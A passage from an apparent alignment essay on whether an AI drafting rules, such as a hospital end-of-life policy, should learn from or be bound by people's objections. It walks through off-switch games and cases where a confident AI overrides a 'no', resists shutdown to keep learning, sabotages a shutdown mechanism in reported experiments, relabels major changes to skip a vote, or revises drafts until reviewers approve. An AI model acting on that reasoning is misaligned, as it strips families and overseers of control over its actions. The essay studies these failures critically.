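People might prefer a revision simply because they saw it last and had put work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them to write only some of the statements that people then ranked. The groups ranked the statements informed by critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the statements' length.

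This result supports premise 3 of the evidence reply, that reactions contain information the proposer lacks. The machine already had everyone's opinions, but people liked its statements better when it also had their critiques, so the critiques were not redundant in the terms of the off-switch games. But 65 words per person is very little information. The hospital AI would have patient files, interviews and memoirs, so the same kind of critique might add much less.

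The critiques also seem to have given minority opinions more weight. People on the minority side of a question made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first drafts gave their opinions a proportional weight of 0.29. In the drafts revised after the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think that the first draft appealed to the majority and drew objections from the minority, and that the machine then took those objections into account.

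Something similar could happen with the hospital AI. Families who are happy with the comfort rule would have little to write, while those with relatives abroad might write a page. Their objections would show where the rule fails, but an AI that used the volume of comments to measure public opinion would overestimate how many families the rule fails. A preference for the revised statements can't settle whether a minority should get more weight than its numbers.

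In 75 groups, participants also preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, though they had some training and could earn a bonus for winning. The comparison had no critique stage for the human mediators, so it measures the quality of the machine's first draft and not the value of reactions.

OpenAI's automated method can't show whether reactions improve a draft either. It proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the reasoning model's rankings closer to the participants' rankings, so it was selecting for better agreement with those same participants. OpenAI acknowledges that it would have to go back and ask the participants about the changes and their effects to find out whether the changes captured what they meant.

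### Readers who had not commented

Most people who live under a set of rules never comment on a draft. The hospitals might hear from two hundred families and then apply the rule to many thousands. A revision could please the families who commented by including their particular points, without being any better for everyone else.

The Habermas Machine experiments don't rule this out. Everyone who compared revised statements with earlier ones had written a critique, including the participants in the extra experiment. The researchers also recruited 155 outside raters, but asked them to compare the machine's statements with human-written ones. These raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority view, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority.

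Researchers could fill the gap by showing the first draft and the revision, in random order, to people who hold a similar mix of views but took no part in the discussion. If these readers preferred the revision about as often as the participants did, the critiques probably revealed something general.

Fish and colleagues did use fresh readers. They assigned each of the five statements to 20 of the 100 people in the second group, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five statements in one go, 78 people said the same of that set. Much of the success may therefore come from offering five different positions and giving people one that suits them. The experiment had no revision step,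 so it can't show whether fresh readers prefer a draft that others have criticised.

Fish and colleagues also define what it means to leave a group out. Suppose n people receive k statements, with each statement assigned to an equal share of them. The set fails if a group of at least n/k people would all rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statements below it. With 100 people and five statements, a failure requires a group of at least 20. When the researchers tested their set against the statements in the simpler set, the largest such group had five people. When they tested the simpler set against the statements in theirs, it had nine. A statement outside both sets could still reveal a failure.

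A set of statements can also show that a community is divided. Three of the five abortion statements were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. The AI in the worked example mistook a divided community for one that put family first. A proposer that drafted several statements and counted how many people each one fitted would be much less likely to mistake two camps for one group in the middle.

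### How well models predict reactions

Critics of ratification say that a capable AI could predict people's verdicts instead of asking for them. Fish and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o could do this. Each person in the first group answered questions about abortion in their own words and rated five sample statements. The researchers hid one rating and had the model predict it from the person's answers and other four ratings. Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points on a 0-to-6 scale.

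They also checked whether the model had correctly ordered pairs of predictions for which the real ratings differed. It was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most mistakes involved ratings only one step apart. When both ratings were of the same statement, so that the model had to tell which person liked it more, it was right 83.3% of the time.

Those predictions depended on extensive input from participants, who had spent a median of 26 minutes on their answers. The model's input also included their ratings of four other statements. The result therefore supports asking people about some rules and predicting their reactions to similar ones. It gives weaker support for predicting reactions from hospital files that nobody wrote for that purpose. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current models may well predict better.

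Predictions were useful in the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. Real critiques improved the result further. A model can be accurate enough to choose between drafts without predicting everything readers would say about them.

With less information about each person, predictions can be much less reliable. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to short drug reviews and to comments on how to improve the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They could not ask the original writers to rate the results, so they used GPT-4o to estimate how satisfied each writer would be. By this measure, their method beat four alternatives on every dataset. But these estimates correlated only weakly with those from the separate GPT-4o procedure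 that their method used to predict the same preferences. At least one of the two procedures was therefore inaccurate, and without ratings from the writers, nobody can tell which.

The agreement that OpenAI reports is also hard to interpret. Participants' rankings matched those of the reasoning model about 80% of the time, but OpenAI had previously trained that model on data related to human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement may be much lower than 80% on these topics, where a company would most need to consult people.

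Errors in prediction may also be systematic. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from a stored profile resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for the profile opinions and 0.649 for the interview opinions, where identical texts score 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user's involvement began with the same phrase. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own assumptions about a topic were replacing the information it had about the user, though the comparison includes only 33 interview opinions, and two people can hold similar views.

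*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found a related error when models re-enacted real groups' discussions. The task didn't involve values, so the size of the error may be different for questions about values. But if the hospital AI made a similar mistake, it would simulate two hundred families, find broad agreement among them, and conclude that it didn't need to ask real families.

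A prediction of a person's values is harder to check than a prediction of a rating, because the person may be wrong about their values too. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people saw a chart of the values an AI inferred for them next to a chart of their own answers to a questionnaire. The two correlated at about 0.58, and 63.6% of the AI's scores were within one point of the person's own. Five of the 20 preferred the AI's chart. *AI and My Values* (2026), which covers the same method, explains that interviewers asked people whether a mismatch showed a blind spot about themselves or a limitation of the AI. For the five who preferred the AI's chart, scoring the AI against the questionnaire may count some of its better guesses as errors, although seeing the chart may simply have persuaded them.

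### Endorsement and reflection

Higher endorsement does not by itself show that a draft is closer to what people would want on reflection. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments made their final choice about 15 minutes after starting on a question. They heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts, so if a group shares a false belief, a revision can include it and become more popular.

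Tessler and colleagues suggest that a participant might endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because it seems to be the outcome of a fair process. For a proposer, this is another kind of approval without agreement. A fair process may be a good reason to accept a rule, but accepting it for that reason is little evidence of whether the person would have chosen it.

An AI can also gain approval by writing vague drafts. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot. One of the top principles was that the AI should "choose the response that has the most good qualities." Few people would object to that, but it doesn't settle which response to choose. The hospital AI could raise its approval rate by replacing the comfort rule with a promise to treat every patient with dignity, but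 a nurse couldn't use that promise to decide when to switch off a ventilator.

Low and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off on Habermolt. They compared ten ways of producing a single group statement, using AI models to score how well each result represented the participants and how easily a policymaker could act on it. No method came first on both. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because AI models did the scoring and it covered only ten debates. Still, if a proposer reports only its approval rate, reviewers can't tell whether a revision resolved their objections or just removed the passage they objected to.

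*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a further objection from Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants never interact directly. A daughter who reads a group statement about ventilators learns roughly what others think, but she can't ask the nurse who disagrees with her why. Such conversations are one way people come to know more and think longer, as extrapolated volition requires.

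Participants' own views became more alike during the experiments, which might be due to reflection or to the AI's influence. A later section covers experiments on how AI-written text changes opinions.

The moral graph comes closer to asking about reflection, because people judged whether a change of values made someone wiser rather than whether they liked the result. One finding suggests that these judgments can reflect more than popularity. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top of a ranking that gives a value more credit when people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values. In a simple vote count, it fell slightly. People without the experience seem to have seen some wisdom in the values of those who had it, but this is only one value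 on one topic.

After the process, 89% of participants thought their own value had a fair position in the graph, even if others had judged another value wiser. But GPT-4 had written the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could measure this effect by having the model write each story in both directions. If most readers in one group thought a nurse became wiser by moving from "follow the family's wishes" to "follow the patient's", and most in a separate group thought the same about a nurse who moved the other way, their answers would be evidence about GPT-4's storytelling and not about which value is wiser.

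## Learning from an answer and being bound by it

In most of these experiments, people's reactions could change an AI's draft but could not stop it. The hospital AI could likewise learn from families' "no" and still put the comfort rule into effect, because the evidence reply gives it a reason to consider their answer but not to obey it.

### Hearing "no" and booking anyway

In the Off-Switch Game, an uncertain robot does best to wait for the human's answer and abide by it if she approves exactly the plans that are good for her. Neth returns to the case in which Rob expects booking Alice's hotel to be worth 40 to her, though it may be worth anything from −10 to 90. Neth then supposes that Alice's answer misleads Rob with probability ε, perhaps because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because Rob mishears her.

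There is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 to her on average. There is a 10% chance that she would dislike it, in which case it is worth −5. If Rob has to do as she says, it books when she would like the hotel and says yes, and also when she would dislike it and mistakenly says yes. Asking is therefore worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

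This falls below 40 once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Above that rate, Rob does better not to be bound by her answer.

| Misleading answers | Asking and obeying is worth | Booking after a "no" is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.50 | −5.0 |
| 1% | 40.09 | −0.8 |
| 2% | 39.68 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 38.45 | 11.1 |

At 2%, Rob would book the hotel no matter what Alice said. After a "no", there is an 84% chance that she really would dislike it, but Rob expects to lose only 5 if she does and to gain 45 if she doesn't.

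Obeying starts to make Rob worse off at the same error rate at which Rob, if free to choose, would start to ignore a "no". The two rates must match because obeying and merely listening lead to different results only when Rob hears "no" and still wants to book. Binding Rob to a "no" adds nothing if the "no" would change its mind anyway, and otherwise makes Rob do something it considers worse. An AI that trusts its own estimates therefore never expects to gain by being bound, though it may gain a great deal by listening. Neth notes that Rob meets all the assumptions of Good's theorem, so it always values free information. Deferring differs from learning because it also takes away an option.

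The more confident Rob is, the fewer misleading answers it will tolerate. If Rob believes the hotel is worth between −a and b, it overrides a "no" when more than a²/(a² + b²) of answers are misleading. This threshold is 31% for Russell's original range of −40 to 60, and about 0.01% for a range of −1 to 99.

A second opinion can help. Suppose that 2% of answers mislead, and a friend who knows Alice's tastes as well as she does also says no. If their mistakes are independent, booking is now worth about −4.8, and Rob gives up the plan. Consulting many families may not stop the hospitals' AI from overriding them, because families who all read the same frightening phrase may make the same mistake. If the AI suspects this, the two-hundredth objection will add little to what it learned from the first few.

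Rob's reasoning is sensible if its initial beliefs are sensible. Neth objects that the Off-Switch Game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values exactly, and correct initial beliefs about those values are presumably just as hard to specify. In an example Neth takes from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough, and gives some weight to the chance of misunderstanding us, it will go ahead without asking. Designers could try to make it believe that people never mislead, but it would then do badly at any task that requires an accurate picture of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

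### Noisy people and confident machines

Neth's Alice is equally likely to mislead Rob whether the hotel would delight her or merely suit her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Her chance of approving a plan worth U to her follows the same formula as a family's vote in Jeon and colleagues' model. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait for her decision is

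Δ = σ² · E[s] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here s is how steeply her chance of approving rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrides what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions are connected to what is good for her. This term grows with the robot's uncertainty, so an uncertain robot will wait even for a fairly noisy human. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random, as when lightning trips the switch. If the robot's average estimate is exactly zero, the second term vanishes, and the robot waits however noisy she is, as long as her decisions are not completely random.

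A confident robot has much less reason to wait for approval. If it is certain that a plan is worth 10 to her and expects her to approve it 95% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting at once is worth 10, so it acts. For a robot with no doubts, waiting is optimal only if she never makes a mistake. Sometimes we want a robot to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a hospital AI that is wrongly certain about the comfort rule would disregard the families' objections as the car would disregard the toddler's.

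Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a robot a noisy observation of a customer's preferences and varied how uncertain it remained. The robot was most useful to customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

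People can also look less rational than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers someone who must choose between two options she cannot compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and an AI that assumes she always has a preference will take this as a sign of limited rationality. If a family cannot compare a patient's comfort with his son's presence, a yes-or-no ballot may produce the same pattern. The AI might then discount the family's answers to other questions, on which the family has a clear view. A ballot that lets people say they cannot choose would reduce this risk.

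### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures what people give up when a robot always obeys. In the paper's model, a human orders a robot to take an action in each round, and the robot decides whether to comply. The human knows her own preferences but sometimes gives a poor order. An obedient robot follows every order. Another kind of robot infers her preferences from all her orders so far and does what it thinks she would like best.

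They prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human never makes a mistake. If she does make mistakes, a robot with a correct model must sometimes disobey to do better for her than her orders would, and it can use her earlier orders to recognise a mistake. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. When she made more mistakes, she eventually gained more from its disobedience, but the gain took longer because the robot learned more slowly from noisy orders.

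All this assumes a correct model. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models lacked some of the features the human cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and the human could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. For the hospitals, leaving out a relevant feature would be the dangerous mistake. An AI with no concept of relatives arriving in time would have to explain the daughter's objection some other way, and might attribute it to grief.

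Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot simply obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model can explain each order on its own. If the model fails to explain many of them, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations, robots that used this test did better than those that did not when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They advise aiming for robots that can judge when to disobey, but say to "err on the side of obedience" until the robots' models are good enough.

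### Faults the AI can't see

A faulty AI can pass that test. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that mistakes two different actions for one. The human always picks the better action, and because the robot can't tell the two apart, it predicts her choice perfectly. It concludes that its model is sound, stops taking orders, and performs the worse action every time. The hospital AI could fail the same way if it treated "approve" and "approve, with an exception for relatives on their way" as the same answer.

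Carey's main example is a programming error. An AI can take a safe path worth 1 to the human or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that someone has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so that the AI values the risky path at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The AI does not know that this can happen. If it has the faulty formula, it expects at least 2 from the risky path whatever the human tells it about θ, so it will not take the safe path even if ordered to.

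Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing if the AI decides whether to follow it, because the faulty AI values shutdown at zero. In 5% of cases, the formula is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she does. If the AI has to obey a shutdown order, she can order the safe path and then shut down any AI that takes the other path. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the AI works and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.9.

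Compulsory shutdown fails again if the AI can avoid reaching the point where she can shut it down. Carey considers compensating the AI for being shut down, so that it has no reason to avoid the button. This works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but fails if it brings a small benefit. A ratification process could have a similar loophole, because a proposer that must obey a rejection might present a major change as a clarification that needs no vote.

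A mistaken prior can cause the same trouble as a mistaken formula. Carey concludes that the ability to stop an AI should come from a small, simple module that its designers can check rigorously and that the AI has no incentive to remove or avoid. This ability should not depend on the designers having got everything else right.

### Fully updated deference

An AI may keep the power to ignore people because it thinks they might be wrong, or because it expects to learn more later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a limitation that their game leaves out the second reason, since the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it can, and then decide.

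Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that thinks one of three goals is correct and pursues the most likely one. When it sees that its programmers are about to switch it off, it infers that the goal it chose was wrong and that either of the other two may be right. It could pursue one of them, compromise between them, or shut down and let people pursue the correct goal themselves. Shutting down can be the best option even if people are much less capable than the AI, because they know what they are aiming for and it doesn't.

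In the hospital version, families reject the comfort rule, which leaves the AI with two other rules it considers equally likely to be right. Suppose the right rule is worth 10 if the AI implements it and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the AI picks one, the expected value is 5. If it withdraws and lets hospital staff write the rule with the families, they will choose correctly but implement it less well, which is worth 6, so the AI withdraws.

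But Arbital adds another option: avoid shutdown, gather more evidence, and act on it. The hospital AI could keep control, interview families until it is 90% sure which rule they want, and impose that one. It expects 9 from this plan, more than it expects from withdrawing. It would have listened carefully to the families, but their rejection would not have removed it from control. Its reason to step aside was that they knew something it didn't, and that reason disappears as it learns.

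Making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal from people wouldn't preserve its reason to accept shutdown. It was willing to shut down only because it expected people's choices to reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn from watching those choices. If nothing it could observe would reduce its uncertainty further, it will average over the remaining possible goals and act as if that average were its fixed goal.

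The problem can also arise long before the AI has finished learning. If it foresees that in a year it will know enough to do better than people, shutting down today would lose that future benefit, so it has a reason to resist even while it is still very uncertain. Arbital suggests that an AI would accept shutdown for the right reason only if it believed that its reasoning would go wrong even after it had taken every warning into account. Nobody has a standard way to build such a belief into an AI.

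Defenders of assistance games reply that this is not a separate problem. If the AI is right that shutting it down would leave people worse off, they should not want to do it. If it is wrong, a more capable AI should have fewer such false beliefs, provided its prior gives people's true values some probability. The remaining dangers are that designers leave the true values out of the prior, and that competition favours AIs that act forcefully over AIs that keep accurate beliefs.

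Critics can accept nearly all of this and still worry. They expect designers to get the prior wrong, or human behaviour to fit many different sets of values, and that is why they wanted an AI that accepts correction. If uncertainty makes an AI accept correction only when the prior is sound, it doesn't help in those cases. Uncertainty might still be useful for a while, if AIs still have a lot to learn and our understanding of human values improves as fast as the AIs do.

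Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the extreme example of an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but does not know the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks what colour they like, hears "red", kills them, and makes red paperclips.

The essay also prints an exchange in which Russell objects that such an AI could exist only if somebody gave it a prior that ruled out everything except paperclips. He says that if the prior missed the truth by only 0.1%, people would probably still do far better than they could without the AI. He adds that staying switched on to gather information is an action people might object to, so a cautious AI would ask permission unless staying on was sure to be harmless. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop asking when it no longer expects useful evidence,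 even if it is still uncertain, and that any learning rule we can now write down would end far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a model of human values that nobody can correct.

How much is lost depends on what the proposer's designers left out. If the proposer has the right considerations but weighs them slightly wrong, Russell's estimate of a small loss is plausible. If it lacks a consideration, as with Yudkowsky's ten commandments, the loss could be very large, and further interviews might not reveal it.

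### A veto as protection

Rob never expects to gain by being bound, so only someone who doubts its model has a reason to bind it. Suppose Alice suspects that Rob has misjudged hotels and that this one would be worth −50 to her, and suppose 2% of her answers mislead. If Rob's model is right, binding it to her answer loses 0.32 on average. If her suspicion is right, an unbound Rob books the hotel and she loses 50, while a bound Rob books only when she mistakenly says yes, which happens 2% of the time, so she loses 1 on average. The veto is therefore worth having if she thinks the chance that Rob's model is wrong in this way is more than about 0.65%, or roughly 1 in 150.

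Rob could do the same calculation if it had thought of the possibility. A veto is most useful against errors that the proposer has not considered, including errors in its model of how people respond. An AI that reads objections as signs of exhaustion can explain away every "no", but if a "no" stops the draft, the AI's interpretation makes no difference until it returns with a new draft.

The protection depends on how well it is enforced. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other instructions. Telling the hospital AI in its instructions that rejections are final would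 therefore be weak protection.

*Human Control* (2023) reported that nobody had yet found an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* has since proposed giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority over the AI's task. The AI ranks every option that complies with the instruction above every option that doesn't, and considers the task only when choosing among those that comply. If it weighed compliance against the task, a sufficiently important task would always outweigh compliance. The proof is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that this kind of preference would be hard for an AI to learn from data.

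A veto is binding even when it is mistaken. If families reject a good rule because they misread it, patients go on receiving painful treatment that they would not have wanted, even if the AI is sure that the families misread the rule. The AI may explain the rule and ask again, but it may not act on the rule unless they approve. The harm grows with the number of people the draft would have helped and with how often reviewers are wrong, and it may be too great to accept if present practice is terrible. A veto also gives the proposer a stronger motive to influence the answers, which affects whether approval can serve as a test.

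The case for protection weakens as people gain good independent evidence that the proposer's model is sound. If the chance of a broken model in Alice's example fell to 1 in 1,000, she would do slightly better by letting Rob override her.

### A veto as authority

A "no" might also bind because the people concerned have the right to decide. Jean-Jacques Rousseau combined this idea with the evidential one in *The Social Contract* (1762), where he argued that every citizen shares a "general will" directed at the common good. In the chapter *Voting*, he writes that an assembly voting on a law is asked whether the law conforms to the general will, rather than whether the assembly approves of it. Each voter gives an opinion on that question, and counting the votes reveals the answer.

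The majority's decision then binds everyone. If I lose the vote, my loss "proves neither more nor less than that I was mistaken" about the general will. Had my opinion won, I would have got the opposite of what I really willed, and so would not have been free. Only the original agreement to form a society needs everyone's consent.

This is quite close to ratification. Extrapolated volition, like the general will, is something people have and can be wrong about, and a family's vote is an opinion about it. Rousseau also says that the more serious the question, the closer the majority required should be to unanimity, while an urgent decision may need a majority of only one. A draft of values for a powerful AI is serious and usually not urgent, so on this view it should need very broad approval, which would let a fairly small minority block it.

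But Rousseau's argument gives a proposer an excuse to ignore the vote. He says the argument holds only while the majority still has the qualities of the general will. In an earlier chapter, *Whether the general will is fallible*, he says the general will is always right but the people are often deceived about it. An AI confident in its own extrapolation could say that the families have been deceived, that their vote has therefore missed their real will, and that overriding them sets them free. If a vote binds because it is correct, someone has to judge when it is wrong and no longer binds.

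In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the philosopher David Estlund criticises Rousseau for requiring an outvoted citizen who thinks a law unjust to conclude that she was mistaken, as well as to obey it. Condorcet's jury theorem might support this demand if voters do better than chance. If each of a thousand voters independently has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is almost certainly right, but at 40% it is almost certainly wrong. A citizen who is sure that the law is unjust can therefore take its passage as a sign that the voters did worse than chance. A proposer that is sure of its draft can infer the same about families who reject it.

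Estlund doubts that a source's high reliability settles moral questions, even for people who accept that the source is reliable. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, and we know that 999 of the statements are true. Someone cuts the deck and turns up "Physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible". Estlund thinks a person who was undecided could grant that the card is almost certainly right and still not accept the statement, because it does not seem right to her. Many readers will disagree with him, but the example shows why families might want more than an author's excellent record before they adopt a draft.

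His alternative, epistemic proceduralism, drops the requirement that a decision be correct. Fairness alone can't explain why majority decisions bind, since tossing a coin is equally fair. The procedure must also tend to get things right, though it need only do better than chance and be the best of the procedures that reasonable people could all accept. Its decisions bind people even when they are mistaken, within limits. The losing side has to comply but may still believe and say that the majority was wrong.

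*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) compares this to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty not to free a convicted prisoner he believes is innocent, and a neighbour has a duty not to punish an acquitted man he believes is guilty. Verdicts create these duties partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth, but the duties don't disappear whenever a jury is wrong.

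Estlund's account gives a very different result for Rob than the expected-value calculation, which has him override Alice when 2% of her answers mislead. For Estlund, a procedure that is right 98% of the time would be far more reliable than it needs to be. He writes about citizens and the state, so applying his account to an AI and a hospital extends it, but it shows how evidence can support authority without each "no" having to change the proposer's mind. Families' reactions need to carry some information for their vote to deserve respect. If they do, the AI has to accept a particular rejection even when it disagrees.

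Estlund also denies that knowing better entitles someone to rule. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know exactly what a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Likewise, the hospital AI could be a better judge of families' reflective values than the families are, but imposing its rule on them would still require a separate argument.

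Authority can also cause harm when people are wrong, and unlike the case for protection, it doesn't lapse as the proposer proves more reliable. The hospitals might establish over many years that the AI's rejected drafts would nearly always have been better than what the families chose. On Estlund's account, the AI would still have to accept those mistakes unless they were grave enough to exceed the limits of that authority, and he does not say precisely where the limits lie. Most of the harm would fall on future patients, many of whom had no vote. Because the decision has authority whatever it is, a mistaken approval would also bind the hospitals, just as a mistaken rejection would.

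## Whether approval can still test a draft it helped to write

A mistaken approval does more harm if everyone takes it as proof that the draft is right. How much an approval proves depends on whether it was an independent check. A check is independent if the thing tested was not fitted to the result and did not influence it. A driving test meets this standard when the examiner picks the route on the day. Passing is much weaker evidence that the learner drives well if she has practised that exact route for a month, and weaker still if her instructor has been doing the examiner favours.

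Using people's reactions to revise a draft can spoil their approval as a test of it in two ways. When the hospital AI rewrites its comfort rule to answer the families' objections, it fits the rule to those families. The families also form their opinions while reading what the AI wrote, so the AI influences the result.

### Revising until it passes

Suppose reviewers miss a wrong draft 20% of the time (an invented figure). If the AI submits five different wrong drafts and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Repeated submissions raise the chance that a wrong draft is approved even if the AI isn't trying to deceive the reviewers.

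Approval after several rejections can still be informative, though. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which developers have a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned AI, and a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. They train an AI, discard it if it fails, and try another idea from the list. The AI that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many failed before it, because each attempt is a new draw from the list. If the developers instead train an AI to pass the test, and the test is easy to get around, the post estimates that the chance falls back to about 10%, the same as with no test.

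By the same reasoning, the fifth draft from a sound method is as trustworthy as the first. But repeated failures are evidence that the method is unsound. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries to define coherent extrapolated volition, something would be extremely wrong with how it generated answers. The attempt that passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

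We can see how fast this can happen with some more invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the hospital AI has a good method, which gets half its drafts right, and a 20% chance that it has a bad one, which gets 2% right. Suppose also that reviewers approve 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones.

| Reviewers first approve | Chance that the approved draft is right |
|---|---|
| The 1st draft | 75% |
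| The 5th draft | 47% |
| The 12th draft | 10% |

The reviewers are equally careful with every draft. Their approval of the twelfth still means less than approval of the first would have, because eleven rejections have made it very likely that the drafting method is bad.

In this example, the AI learns from a rejection only that the draft failed. If reviewers explain their objections, the AI can tailor its next draft to those particular reviewers, which is closer to training on the test set.

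### Data held back

Statisticians face this problem too, so they usually split their data into a training set for building a model and a holdout set for testing it. The test is fair because the holdout set had no influence on the model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if an analyst revises the model in response to the test and then reuses the same holdout set, the second result can make the model look better than it is.

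They generated random data in which each example had 10,000 attributes and a label that was in effect a coin toss, so no model could be expected to predict more than 50% of the labels on new data. A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the training set, kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set, and combined the best 500. The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout set, because each check had let through a few coincidences and combining them raised the score. Something similar happens if families strike out the clauses they dislike and then vote on what is left.

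Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to limit what the analyst learns from the holdout set. If a result is about the same on the holdout set as on the training set, the analyst is told only that they match. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout figure with random noise added, and each mismatch uses up part of a fixed budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses such a scheme can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues say that before their work, the only known safe approach was to collect a fresh holdout set each time.

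They also prove a bound that applies quite directly to ratification. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout set fits in k bits, the analyst's next step can take at most 2ᵏ forms. The chance that it goes wrong is therefore at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data, so each extra bit at most doubles the bound.

Suppose any wrong draft has a 1% chance of getting past a randomly chosen panel of families. If the panel only says yes or no, every panel that rejects the first draft gets the same second draft, and so on, so the risk of approving a wrong draft in five attempts is at most 5%. If the panel also returns three bits of comment, the next draft can be any of eight, and the risk from that draft alone may be as high as 8%. A page of comments contains thousands of bits, which makes the bound useless. The actual risk may be lower, since an honest AI would not search for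 the draft that best exploits a panel's mistakes. But the bound explains why Yudkowsky counted the bits that reviewers pass back.

### Drafts that change their readers

People change as they read, unlike a data set, which stays the same however often an analyst looks at it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write a paragraph of opinion on each of three political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from the person's notes, their paragraph, or just their score on an agreement scale. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and about half the time their reason was that it reflected their opinion better.

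Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. In the AI's version, they rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme and the writers 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales. Most participants had said they didn't want an AI to make their views seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning people that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it.

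Röttger and colleagues also trained models to select AI paragraphs that distorted the writer's stance less. This reduced the distortion, but people liked the selected paragraphs less. A proposer that chose drafts purely for approval would therefore tend to choose the more distorted ones, even without intending to mislead anyone.

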